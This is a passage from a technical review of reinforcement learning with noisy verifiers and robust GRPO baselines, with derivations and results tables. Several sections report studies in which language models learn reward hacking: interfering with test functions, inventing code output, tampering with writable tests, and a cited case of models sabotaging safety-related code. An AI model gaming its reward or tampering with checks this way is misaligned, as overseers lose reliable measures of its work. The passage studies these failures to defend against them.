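| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6 → 77.6, 77.4 → 77.4 | 50.0 → 60.0, 52.5 → 57.7 | 62.6 → 61.8, 61.3 → 61.6 |

On MATH-500, the largest benchmark here, the average gain is 0.7 points, and for the 7B model it is zero. The gains on AMC 2023 reach ten points, which is four problems. On AIME 2024, which is not in the table, one 7B configuration fell from 16.7% to 10.0%, a drop of two problems. None of these results include the spread over repeated runs. The GRPO baseline worked surprisingly well despite the noise, raising the 1.5B model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 35.8% to about 56%. GRPO's bounded advantages probably help, since a huge reward distorts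 the advantages in its own group but cannot dominate the batch.

The second task was drone navigation, in which a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model follows written directions to a target. This test used ARE without the two-model exchange or injected noise. The success rate rose from 2.7% to 3.0% in familiar environments, and from 3.7% to 6.3% and from 2.3% to 4.7% in two sets of unfamiliar ones. The percentages fit sets of 300 flights each, in which case the gains are one, eight and seven flights. The average distance from the target also fell in every set, by 9 to 21 metres.

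The paper's simulations give reasons to prefer a simpler estimator. The next table shows the average absolute error for 200 values with a true mean of 1.

| Data | Mean | ARE | Cauchy loss, no blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gaussian, 5% replaced by values 100 above or below the mean | 1.28 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Skewed (log-normal) | 0.44 | 2.44 | 2.38 |
| Symmetric, with nothing within 1 of the mean | 0.41 | 1.33 | 1.44 |

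ARE handles the planted outliers well, but so does the Cauchy loss, a fixed member of the same family (α = 0) that needs no blocks or fitting. On the skewed data, ARE's error is more than five times the mean's and does not shrink with 5,000 values, although Li and colleagues list skewed data among the cases where ARE has its clearest benefits. ARE's estimate is even farther from the expected reward than the distribution's median, which is 2.08 below the mean.

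The last row matters most for verifiers because its values, like pass/fail rewards, form two clumps with a gap between them. ARE tends to settle near one of the clumps instead of in the middle. With pass/fail rewards, an estimator that adapts to the majority would put the baseline close to 0 on hard prompts and close to 1 on easy ones. A median does much the same with considerably less computation.

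## Random verifier errors and how much of them training survives

Random verifier errors slow training but do not push it in the wrong direction, as long as the false-positive and false-negative rates add up to less than 100%. In the best-replicated experiment with injected errors, a model lost only about two points when 30% of verdicts were wrong. Wrong answer keys and lenient judges can do lasting damage because their errors depend on the prompt or the answer. Several methods use estimated error rates to correct the rewards, but in the simplest case the correction only rescales the training step.

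### The average update under random errors

Let f be the verifier's false-positive rate and m its false-negative rate, and suppose that both are the same for every prompt and answer. If r*(y) is the true reward of answer y, either 1 or 0, the recorded reward r has the average

E[r | y] = f + (1 − f − m) r*(y).

The constant f cancels from the policy gradient, as a baseline does. For any leave-one-out baseline b, whether mean or median, this leaves

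E[(r − b) ∇log π(y|x)] = (1 − f − m) ∇J.

The signal factor is 1 − f − m. With f = 10% and m = 20%, it is 0.7, so the average update is 70% as long as with a perfect verifier and points the same way. If the two rates add up to 100%, correct and wrong answers pass equally often and the average update is zero. If they add up to more than 100%, training makes the policy worse. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, identify the factor as Youden's index, an old measure of how well a test separates two groups.

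The signal factor is 0.90 for the rule checker, which has no false positives and 10.4% false negatives on MATH-500. It is 0.50 for the model verifier, which has 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives.

GRPO's divisor complicates this, because errors also change the spread of the rewards. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, an ICML paper, prove that the average GRPO update shrinks by

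(1 − f − m) · σ/σ̃,

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards on the prompt and σ̃ that of the recorded ones. The table gives this factor for large groups.

| Solve rate | f = 10%, m = 0 | f = 0, m = 10% | Both 10% | Both 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 2% | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

False positives do far more damage than false negatives on hard prompts, and the reverse is true on easy prompts. The number in the table is also the correlation between recorded and true rewards. Averaging out the noise multiplies the number of rollouts needed by roughly one over the square of that correlation. At a 2% solve rate, this factor is 6.6 with 10% false positives but only 1.1 with 10% false negatives.

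### Errors that depend on the prompt or the answer

If error rates vary between prompts, each prompt has its own signal factor, and some factors can be negative even when the average is high. Suppose the answer key for a problem is wrong. Every correct answer then fails, so m is 1, and f is the share of wrong answers that match the key. The signal factor is therefore −f. If the policy gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the key's wrong answer 30% of the time, then f is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Training then lowers the probability of the correct answer half as strongly as a correct key would raise it.

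If one such problem in ten has a wrong key and the other keys are perfect, the average signal factor is 0.85. A verifier that makes random errors and has the same average would slow learning slightly on every problem. With the wrong key, learning on the other nine problems is unaffected, but the model gets worse at the tenth as training continues.

When errors depend on the answer, their rates change as the policy changes. In the earlier example of a leaky test suite, the accepted wrong program made up 20 of every 90 wrong answers, so f was 22% and the signal factor was 0.78. That factor correctly predicts that the first update to the correct program is 0.07 instead of 0.09. But the same update makes the accepted wrong program more common. As its share of the wrong answers grows, f rises towards 1 and the signal factor falls towards zero.

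*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers, a task with an exact verifier that the researchers could corrupt in controlled ways. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed final accuracy. Rejecting every correct answer that used a common LaTeX delimiter also caused only a delay, because the policy stopped using the delimiter.

Accepting wrong answers numerically close to the right one was worse. The false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps, and accuracy stalled below its normal level. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to almost zero as the policy began writing code and inventing its output.

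### Errors shared by a whole group

Plesner and colleagues' whole-group flip, which turns every reward r into 1 − r, reverses every advantage. If it happens with probability e, the expected advantage vector is

(1 − e)A + e(−A) = (1 − 2e)A.

The result holds for each group separately, with GRPO's divisor included. Independent flips at the same rate leave less of the signal. On a prompt with a 10% solve rate, flipping every reward in 20% of groups leaves 60% of the average update, whereas flipping each reward independently with 20% probability leaves 41%.

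Groups with equal rewards account for part of this difference. If all eight rollouts fail, a whole-group flip gives them all a reward of 1, and the group still contributes no update. With independent flips at a rate of 10%, 57% of such groups get at least one false pass. Correlated errors therefore harm the average update less than independent ones, as long as the errors are drawn afresh each time.

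Plesner and colleagues point out two limits to the formula. When a probability ratio is outside GRPO's clipping range, the contributions of A and −A no longer cancel, and the remainder pulls the ratio back towards the range. Their training code also gives −0.25 to any response without a code block, and the flips don't change this penalty, so the policy still learns to produce code blocks even when half of all groups are flipped.

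### Training with flipped rewards

In the main experiment, Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems with 16 rollouts per prompt. The reward was the fraction of three unit tests that a rollout passed. For evaluation, they ran the unmodified tests on 90 other problems and averaged the scores at two late checkpoints. Each setting had three to six training runs.

| Groups flipped | Late reward | Change from clean, in points | 95% interval |
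|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | – | – |
| 5% | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The estimated loss stays within one point at error rates up to 20%, but the intervals at 20% include a loss of nearly three points. These intervals reflect only the variation between training runs, not the choice of 90 problems.

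Errors specific to one rollout did more harm than shared errors at the same 10% rate. The table gives the best reward in each setting.

| What flips, with probability 10% | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for all rollouts | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All test results of one rollout | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single test results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

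Shared errors lowered performance by about one point and rollout-specific errors by three to five, which fits the calculation above. However, most settings had only one or two runs.

The format penalty makes these results look more reassuring than they are. The untrained model scored 0.487, partly because its answers often ran out of tokens before they reached any code. In a separate series of runs, one random decision per group determined whether all passed tests were marked as failed, and another determined whether all failed tests were marked as passed. With both probabilities at 50%, the average advantage carries no information about correctness, but the reward still peaked at 0.781. So the policy can make about 70% of the improvement from 0.487 to 0.900 without a signal that, on average, distinguishes right programs from wrong ones. The flips put only the remaining improvement at risk,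 and a two-point loss is a larger share of that than of the whole improvement.

A smaller test used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The best score was 0.600 with correct rewards and 0.603 with 30% of groups flipped, against 0.540 before training. Each setting had one run.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language-model judges that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the reward measured by real tests peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after about 40 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's own scores kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of false positives, because each judge was used in only one run and graded a different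 policy's answers. Still, the smaller judge's run looks like a policy learning what its judge wrongly accepts, which random flips cannot reproduce.

### Whether more training recovers the loss

Rad and colleagues argue that random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. They model GRPO on a prompt with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer. If z is the probability of the wrong one and η the learning rate, then

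dz/dt = −η · (1 − f − m)/σ̃ · z²(1 − z)².

From any starting point between 0 and 1, z falls to 0 if the signal factor is positive and rises to 1 if it is negative. In the paper's test, Qwen2.5-3B trained on Python problems for two epochs at various error rates, and held-out accuracy rose or fell depending on the factor's sign.

The same model shows why a delay can look permanent. Without false negatives, z eventually shrinks as 1/t², because σ̃ shrinks too and dividing by it amplifies the few remaining failures. With any false negatives, σ̃ stays above zero and z shrinks only as 1/t. Cutting the failure rate tenfold then takes ten times as much training instead of about three times.

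El Mansouri and colleagues are more pessimistic. They prove that training settles at a lower accuracy because errors weaken the reward but not the penalty (with coefficient β) for moving away from a reference policy. This effect is tiny at their setting of β = 0.01. Without a group divisor, the optimum multiplies the reference odds of a right answer by exp((1 − f − m)/β). Even with f = 40% and m = 50%, the optimal policy would fail only 0.04% of the time on a prompt that the reference policy solves 10% of the time. The large losses in their experiments, described below, must therefore come mostly from slow and noisy learning.

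*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports experiments that trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with injected verifier errors. The accuracy gap persisted even with many more rollouts per prompt, which counts against the idea that enough compute always closes it. However, extra rollouts only average out noise and do not restore the length of the average update, so a longer run would test Rad and colleagues' prediction more directly.

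### Training on wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study persistent errors in the answer key. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 12,769 mathematics problems, each keyed to a wrong answer that the model itself had produced. Compared with training on correct keys, final accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box worked as well as training on the wrong keys, or better.

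When the answer keys were random integers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Almost no rollouts match such a key, so most groups contribute no update. A rare accidental match receives GRPO's largest possible advantage, which may explain the drop.

These results contradict *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025), which reported that the same model, trained entirely on wrong labels, came within five points of clean training on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang checked the same labels with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker, a model judge and manual inspection, and removed the 16.4% that were or might have been correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the original checker had missed an equivalent form, so training on the supposedly wrong labels sometimes rewarded correct answers.

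Rewarding the model for boxing its answers, whether or not they are correct, also improves it, so some of the improvement is unrelated to correctness. Shao and colleagues suggested that training brings out reasoning habits the model learned in pretraining. An improvement over the model before reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that training tolerates wrong rewards. Comparing the model with one trained on correct rewards is more informative.

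Zhu and Kang's findings conflict less with those of Plesner and colleagues than their titles suggest. With 10% wrong keys, the loss was 1.5 points, well inside the interval for 10% whole-group flips. The results diverge at higher rates because the errors act differently:

- **Resampled flips** lower the signal factor on every prompt. The policy can make up for this with time until the factor gets close to zero, so the damage is small up to 30% and severe at 50%.
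- **Wrong keys** make the factor zero or negative on some prompts and leave it intact on the others. The damage grows steadily with the share of wrong keys, reaching 9.8 points at 100%, and more training does not repair it.

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that a model still learned well with 40% of its rewards flipped at random. Zhu and Kang object that random flips do not resemble the errors of a deterministic checker with a wrong key, which gives the same wrong verdict every time.

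Human annotators made errors in BIRD, a dataset of questions to translate into database queries. Of 600 sampled training examples, 372 needed correction. Across five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the original examples gave accuracies 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones.

Changing the algorithm did not help. With 50% wrong answer keys in mathematics, Dr. GRPO, DAPO and three other variants scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with correct keys. None beat GRPO trained with the same wrong keys by more than two points on every benchmark. A leave-one-out median would have the same problem because it cannot turn a negative signal factor into a positive one.

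### Noise-corrected GRPO

If the error rates are known, a simple formula turns each recorded reward into an unbiased estimate of the true one:

r̂ = (r − f) / (1 − f − m).

With f = 10% and m = 20%, the reward for a pass becomes 1.29 and the reward for a failure becomes −0.14. The reward then averages 1 for a correct answer, which passes 80% of the time, and 0 for a wrong one.

Subtracting the group mean removes the f in the numerator:

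r̂_i − mean(r̂) = (r_i − mean(r)) / (1 − f − m).

When the error rates are the same for every prompt, the correction therefore multiplies all advantages in Dr. GRPO by the same constant. AdamW largely cancels this constant, so the main lasting effect may be a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In this example, the effective β falls from 0.01 to 0.007.

In GRPO, the standard deviation grows by the same constant and the correction cancels completely. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replace the divisor with √Z, where Z estimates the variance of the true rewards:

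Z = Var(r̂) − [ r̄ m(1 − m) + (1 − r̄) f(1 − f) ] / (1 − f − m)².

Here r̄ is the mean of the corrected rewards, and the subtracted term is the variance that the errors add. Besides rescaling the step, this version gives extra weight to the prompts on which errors had weakened the update most.

To estimate the reward model's error rates, *Robust Baselines for Group-Relative Policy Training with Contaminated Rewards* sets aside 20% of the training problems, corrupts half of their reference answers by changing numbers or adding bugs to code, and counts the reward model's mistakes on both halves. On GSM8K, this gives 747 correct and 747 wrong answers, enough to estimate the signal factor to within about 0.05. These rates may not apply to training, because the reward model may accept a policy's own mistakes more often than it accepts reference solutions with altered numbers, and the policy's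 mistakes change as it learns.

The next table shows accuracy on GSM8K after training with Dr. GRPO, with five rollouts per prompt and independent flips at known rates. The figure before each arrow is without the correction, and the figure after is with it.

| f and m | Signal factor | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 | 74.3 | 65.7 |
| 5% and 15% | 0.8 | 71.1 → 71.8 | 60.1 → 70.6 |
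| 10% and 20% | 0.7 | 69.4 → 71.2 | 59.8 → 71.0 |
| 20% and 30% | 0.5 | 65.9 → 70.6 | 53.0 → 68.5 |
| 30% and 40% | 0.3 | 62.2 → 68.3 | 50.2 → 54.7 |
| 40% and 50% | 0.1 | 48.4 → 56.3 | 35.0 → 38.5 |

The correction also helped in all six further comparisons with larger models on MATH, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gains. But with Llama-3.2-1B, the correction beat training on perfect rewards by up to five points, and removing a bias cannot explain that. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. Since it only multiplies the advantages by a constant here, the natural control would be uncorrected runs with a smaller penalty or a higher learning rate, but the paper does not report any.

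With real reward models and estimated rates, Dr. GRPO gained 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K, and 0.1 and 1.5 points on APPS, a set of programming problems.

For GRPO itself, their results happen to show how much accuracy can vary by chance. Applying r̂ but keeping the usual standard deviation should reproduce plain GRPO exactly, but with one reward model this version reached 72.8% accuracy and plain GRPO reached 76.5%. Runs that differ only by rounding can thus end up 3.7 points apart. The full correction with √Z beat plain GRPO by 2.7 and 2.8 points with the two reward models, which is smaller than that gap.

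### Backward and forward corrections

Cai, Wang and colleagues propose two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). The backward correction makes the reward unbiased, and for pass/fail verdicts it again gives r̂. The forward correction weights each answer's score ∇log π and needs only the false-negative rate. They estimate that rate during training by having a language model recheck answers that the verifier rejected. They found the forward correction more stable under heavy noise.

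The simplest weights that fit this description are m for a pass and −(1 − m) for a failure. The average weight is then

- correct answer: (1 − m)m − m(1 − m) = 0
- wrong answer: fm − (1 − f)(1 − m) = −(1 − f − m).

The average update is (1 − f − m)∇J, the same as without a correction. Both weights equal r − (1 − m), so the correction amounts to using a fixed baseline of 1 − m, which can change only how noisy the update is. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* similarly says that the correction of Cai and colleagues effectively changes the learning rate, but notes that it recovered the accuracy lost to random errors.

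### Down-weighting uncertain groups

Stable GRPO (S-GRPO), which Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) propose in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, is mainly concerned with correct final answers that follow from faulty reasoning. It treats these as false positives and assumes that every reward flips with the same probability e. From a group's pass rate r̄, it estimates the true rate as t = (r̄ − e)/(1 − 2e), limited to between 0 and 1. It then multiplies all of the group's GRPO advantages by

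w = (1 − 2e) √(t(1 − t)) / √(r̄(1 − r̄)).

This weight minimises the expected squared difference between the weighted advantage and the true one. It equals the estimated correlation between recorded and true rewards, which is also the factor by which random errors already shrink the average GRPO update. Noise-corrected GRPO divides by approximately this factor to restore the update, while S-GRPO multiplies by it again. The table shows these opposite effects on the advantage of a passing rollout in a group of eight, where ε is the small minimum that El Mansouri and colleagues set for Z.

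| Passes in the group | GRPO | Noise-corrected, 10% flips | S-GRPO, 10% flips | Noise-corrected, 15% flips | S-GRPO, 15% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 4.68 | 1.11 | 1.25/√ε | 0 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 2.13 | 1.25 | 2.55 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 1.26 | 0.70 |

With one pass and 15% flips, errors alone would produce more variance than the group shows. Z is then negative and the minimum applies, so an ε of 10⁻⁴ would give the pass an advantage of 125. S-GRPO gives the same group a weight of zero. Caution is reasonable, since about two thirds of recorded passes are false at a 5% solve rate with 10% flips. But a weight of zero also discards genuine lone successes, as trimming the update would. Neither paper compares the two methods.

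Shen and colleagues tune e rather than estimate it, using 10% for a 7B model and 15% for smaller ones. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | S-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 46.3 | 47.3 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.3 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 |

The paper scores its own runs by averaging each run's three best checkpoints, which inflates all of those scores, and it takes the Dr. GRPO figures for the two larger models from earlier papers. In a separate test with 20% random flips, GRPO made no clear progress in 100 steps while S-GRPO kept learning. This shows that S-GRPO starts learning faster under noise, but doesn't show that it reaches a higher final accuracy.

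### When a correction only rescales the step

What a correction can repair depends on how finely it distinguishes error rates.

| Error rates used | Divisor | Effect on the average update |
|---|---|---|
| One pair for all prompts | None | Multiplies every prompt's update by the same constant |
| One pair for all prompts | Group standard deviation of r̂ | None |
| One pair for all prompts | √Z, or S-GRPO's weight | Changes how much each prompt counts |
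| A separate pair for each prompt | None | Changes how much each prompt counts, and can reverse a prompt's update |
| Rates for different kinds of answer | Any | Can change which answers training reinforces |

All the experiments with these three methods used one pair of rates for the whole dataset. Zhu and Kang gave Cai and colleagues' forward correction the true overall noise rate for their wrong answer keys, but it didn't consistently improve results. On BIRD, models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on corrected data. Nobody can tell from an overall rate which problems have a negative signal factor, and anyone who could identify them would do better to fix their answer keys.

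## Robust baselines when the policy exploits the reward

Random verifier errors occur at roughly the same rate whatever the policy does, but each update makes a successful hack more common, so the share of wrong rewards in a group grows during training. An estimator that withstands three wrong rewards in eight can therefore protect a group only until more than three are wrong. With pass/fail rewards, it does not hold back the hack even at the start.

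### A group of hacks and failures

Suppose a share h of the rollouts for a prompt hack the reward and get 1, while the rest fail and get 0. With the group mean as the baseline, each hack has an advantage of 1 − h and each failure has −h. With the median, the baseline is 0 when fewer than half the rollouts hack, so hacks have an advantage of 1 and failures have 0. When more than half hack, the median is 1, so hacks have an advantage of 0 and failures have −1. This still favours hacking, because the probability taken from failures goes to hacks.

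The last two columns of the table give the average update to the log-odds of hacking when the policy hacks with probability h. The update subtracts one shared baseline from the rewards in a group of eight and uses no divisor.

| Hack share h | Mean: hack, failure | Median: hack, failure | Average update, mean | Average update, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90, −0.10 | 1, 0 | 0.079 | 0.089 |
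| 25% | 0.75, −0.25 | 1, 0 | 0.164 | 0.166 |
| 50% | 0.50, −0.50 | 0.50, −0.50 | 0.219 | 0.182 |
| 75% | 0.25, −0.75 | 0, −1 | 0.164 | 0.166 |
| 90% | 0.10, −0.90 | 0, −1 | 0.079 | 0.089 |

Every update is positive, so both baselines push the policy towards the hack whatever share h of rollouts hack. The update is h(1 − h) times the prompt's weight under a shared baseline, which is 7/8 for the mean and 1 − 17.5[h(1 − h)]³ for the median. The median therefore pushes up to 14% harder than the mean when fewer than about 26% or more than about 74% of rollouts hack, and more weakly in between. With leave-one-out baselines, both updates are exactly h(1 − h).

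Because h(1 − h) is small when hacks are rare, a hack can stay hard to notice for much of a run and then spread quickly. In this one-logit model, with large groups and no divisor, the hack rate takes 3.6 times as many steps to rise from 1% to 10% as from 10% to 90%. GRPO's divisor enlarges the early updates and reduces that ratio to 1.3.

Correct answers in the group do not help the baseline. In a group with five hacks, one correct answer and two failures, the correct answer and each hack get the same advantage, which is 0 with the median and 0.25 with the mean.

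### Why rare hacks gain the most

With GRPO's divisor, the advantage of a hack depends on how many rollouts in its group pass. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li and colleagues derive it for a group of G rollouts of which k pass:

A = √( (G − 1)(G − k) / (Gk) ).

A passing rollout's reward is (G − k)/G above the group mean. The standard deviation, with G − 1 in the denominator, is √(k(G − k)/(G(G − 1))). Dividing the first by the second gives the formula, which assumes that all rollouts that do not pass share one lower reward. The table shows the values for G = 16, along with the values the same divisor gives under a median baseline.

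| Passing rollouts k | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of each pass, mean | 3.75 | 2.56 | 1.68 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Advantage of each pass, median | 4.00 | 2.93 | 2.24 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum over all passes, mean | 3.75 | 5.12 | 6.71 | 7.75 | 6.71 | 3.75 | 0 |

A hack gets the largest advantage when it is the only response in its group to pass. The group's mean reward is then close to 0, so the hack's reward is far above it, and the rewards vary little, so the standard deviation that divides the difference is small. The total advantage across all passing responses is largest when half the group passes, but each hack then gets a smaller advantage than a lone hack would.

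A lone genuine success gets the same 3.75, so any baseline that answers the rare-success objection by keeping it also keeps a lone hack.

Hacks therefore get the largest advantages on prompts that the policy cannot solve. If 12 of 16 rollouts solve a prompt without hacking and one more passes by hacking, the hack gets an advantage of 0.47. If the hack is the only pass, its advantage is eight times as large.

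### Hack rates without protection

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) presents a test environment the three built for this problem. In it, Qwen3-4B solves LeetCode programming problems and can interfere with the function that tests its program if it finds out how, though it almost never tries to before training.

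Li and colleagues continued an unprotected GRPO run in this environment for 40 steps from step 80, when 24.2% of training rollouts were hacks. The hack rate averaged 53.4% over the last ten steps and 50.3% over all 40, so most of the rise came early. Eight hacks in a group of 16 are enough to break the median. If the hacks had been spread evenly over prompts, the share of groups with at least that many would have risen from 2% to 70%.

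The 53.4% hack rate understates how far the behaviour had spread, because Li and colleagues count a rollout as a hack only if its program fails the real tests. Another 37.0% of the late rollouts were correct, and every one of these also interfered with the test function. In all, 98.3% of rollouts tried to interfere with it. Training also reinforces the habit through correct answers, even though their rewards are accurate.

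*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a smaller environment where hacking can be measured exactly. The model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, but it can also tamper with the problem or its test. The training reward depends on the test, while a hidden check of the arithmetic shows whether the answer is right. Of eight instruction-tuned models trained with GRPO, only two learned to hack, and one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, ended with a hacking rate of about 60%. The other six got better at the actual task despite the loophole.

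Fine-tuning before GRPO changed that result. Khalifa and colleagues first trained the models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, of which 1.2% happened to be hacks. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B then began GRPO with hack rates near zero, but they learned the exploit within 100 steps, and their hack rates exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B's hack rate stayed near zero. In another test with 2,000 fine-tuning examples, hacking started earlier when a larger share of the examples were hacks. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports separate runs in the same environment, with hacks in 10% of the demonstrations. In those runs, training on the test-based reward alone also quickly led to exploitation.

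A low hack rate at the start of GRPO is thus weak evidence of safety. The models that went on to hack almost every time showed little or no hacking at first, so a baseline tuned on their first batches would have been tuned on data with few or no hacks.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, gave Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B write access to the tests for medium and hard LeetCode problems. Many early rollouts tried to tamper with the tests, but most attempts failed. After about ten steps the models went back to trying to solve the problems but solved few, and from around step 25 they returned to tampering, this time successfully. The final hack rates were 99.9% and 78.9%, and without write access the trained models solved only 1.2% and 1.9% of the test problems. Both models went through these three phases with all five random seeds.

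Wu and Tang attribute the return to hacking to the scarcity of honest reward. Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems and never went back to hacking on them, although Llama did. The more tightly they limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, the sooner hacking returned.

The policy gradient gives a simple reason for this. Suppose hacks and correct answers both earn 1, all other answers earn 0, and each kind of answer has its own logit. The log of the ratio of hacks to correct answers then changes in proportion to

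(P(hack) − P(correct)) · (1 − pass rate).

Whichever of the two the policy already produces more often increases its lead, and the lead grows more slowly as the pass rate approaches 1. This expression contains no leave-one-out baseline. The rule is only approximate for a language model, which uses the same parameters for all kinds of answers, but it fits both of Wu and Tang's experiments.

A loophole does not always lead to hacking. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit produced less hacking than the researchers expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a hack over from one problem to another. In the LeetCode environment, by contrast, one loophole works on every problem, so a policy needs to generalise less.

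Developers of large models have also encountered reward hacking. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports using a second language model to watch for it in coding tasks during a frontier reasoning model's training. Khalifa and colleagues also summarise a 2025 study of Claude models that learned to hack coding tasks and then sabotaged safety-related code in unrelated settings.

### What bounding does to a graded reward

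With graded rewards, a hack may score far above any honest answer. Bounding the advantage can then limit how much the hack gains from its score, but it cannot change the order of the responses. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO's advantage always rises with the reward within a group, so a higher-scoring hack gets a higher advantage whatever its quality. Median, trimmed and Huber centres also preserve the order because they subtract the same number from every reward, and the bounded map in RoVR-GSPO preserves it because the map is an increasing function.

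Bounding can leave some reinforcement for honest answers. Suppose the 8.0 in Example A comes from a hack that earns 8.0 every time, and each additional hack replaces the best remaining honest answer. The table shows the hacks' share of all positive advantage in the group, with κ = 0.5 for the bounded map.

| Hacks in a group of eight | GRPO | Median centre and bounded map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 54% |
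| 2 | 100% | 84% |
| 3 | 100% | 97% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

With one hack in the group, the bounded version gives nearly half its reinforcement to the better honest answers, whereas GRPO suppresses all of them. The hack therefore spreads more slowly relative to honest learning. But it still spreads, because its advantage falls only from 2.64 to 2.04, and the benefit is gone once the group contains four hacks. With five, the median equals the hack's reward of 8.0, so the hacks get an advantage of 0 and the three honest answers get almost identical penalties. The update then no longer distinguishes a good honest answer from a bad one.

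Bounding can stop a hack that rarely works. Suppose honest answers earn 0.45, and a hack earns 8.0 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Without a bound, the hack has the higher average reward when p exceeds 5.6%. With the bounded map centred at 0.45, a successful hack counts for 0.50 and a failed one for −0.33, so training suppresses the hack when p is below about 40%. Clipping recorded rewards at 1 raises this threshold slightly, to 45%.

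This can prevent the hack, but it only delays it if the policy gets better at hacking. In Wu and Tang's runs, the early attempts failed and the later ones worked, and a hack that works every time exceeds all of these thresholds. The bound would also suppress a legitimate but risky approach, like the ambitious GPU programs in the earlier example.

GRPO's bound on advantages did not stop the policy from exploiting the reward in one experiment. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward model that received its answers through a faulty interface. With eight rollouts per prompt, no advantage could exceed 2.65. The recorded reward still rose from −1.9 to 9.6, above the 8.9 of a reference answer, and by step 235 the average answer had reached the limit of 2,048 tokens.

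*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison between algorithms. It trains vision-language models with a reward of 5 for one fixed response and −1 for everything else, then uses a much larger model to judge which of the trained models' outputs are hacks.

| Algorithm | Outputs judged to be hacks |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48% to 53% across model sizes |
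| RLOO | 67% to 68% across model sizes |
| DAPO | 67.2% at 2B, 48.5% at 4B, 45.5% at 8B |

Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's normalisation dilutes extreme rewards, which is plausible. When one output in a group scores 5 and the rest score −1, RLOO gives it an advantage of 6, while GRPO gives it the same advantage as if it had scored 1 and the rest 0. But DAPO normalises in the same way and did as badly as RLOO at 2 billion parameters, so normalisation cannot be the whole explanation. GRPO also gained reward most slowly, so it may have done better partly because it was at an earlier stage of the same process. Even so, about half its outputs were hacks.

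A theoretical result in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) supports this. The paper models a policy that can pursue the real task or an easier side reward, such as brevity. In its example, the easy behaviour always earns the side reward and earns the task reward 10% of the time. The intended behaviour earns both rewards 10% of the time, and in the remaining cases it earns only the task reward, with probability 0.9. If training adds the two rewards, the easy behaviour averages 1.10 and the intended one 1.01. GRPO, Dr. GRPO and the exact policy gradient at first favour the intended behaviour, which starts out nine times as common, but all three then converge on the easy one.

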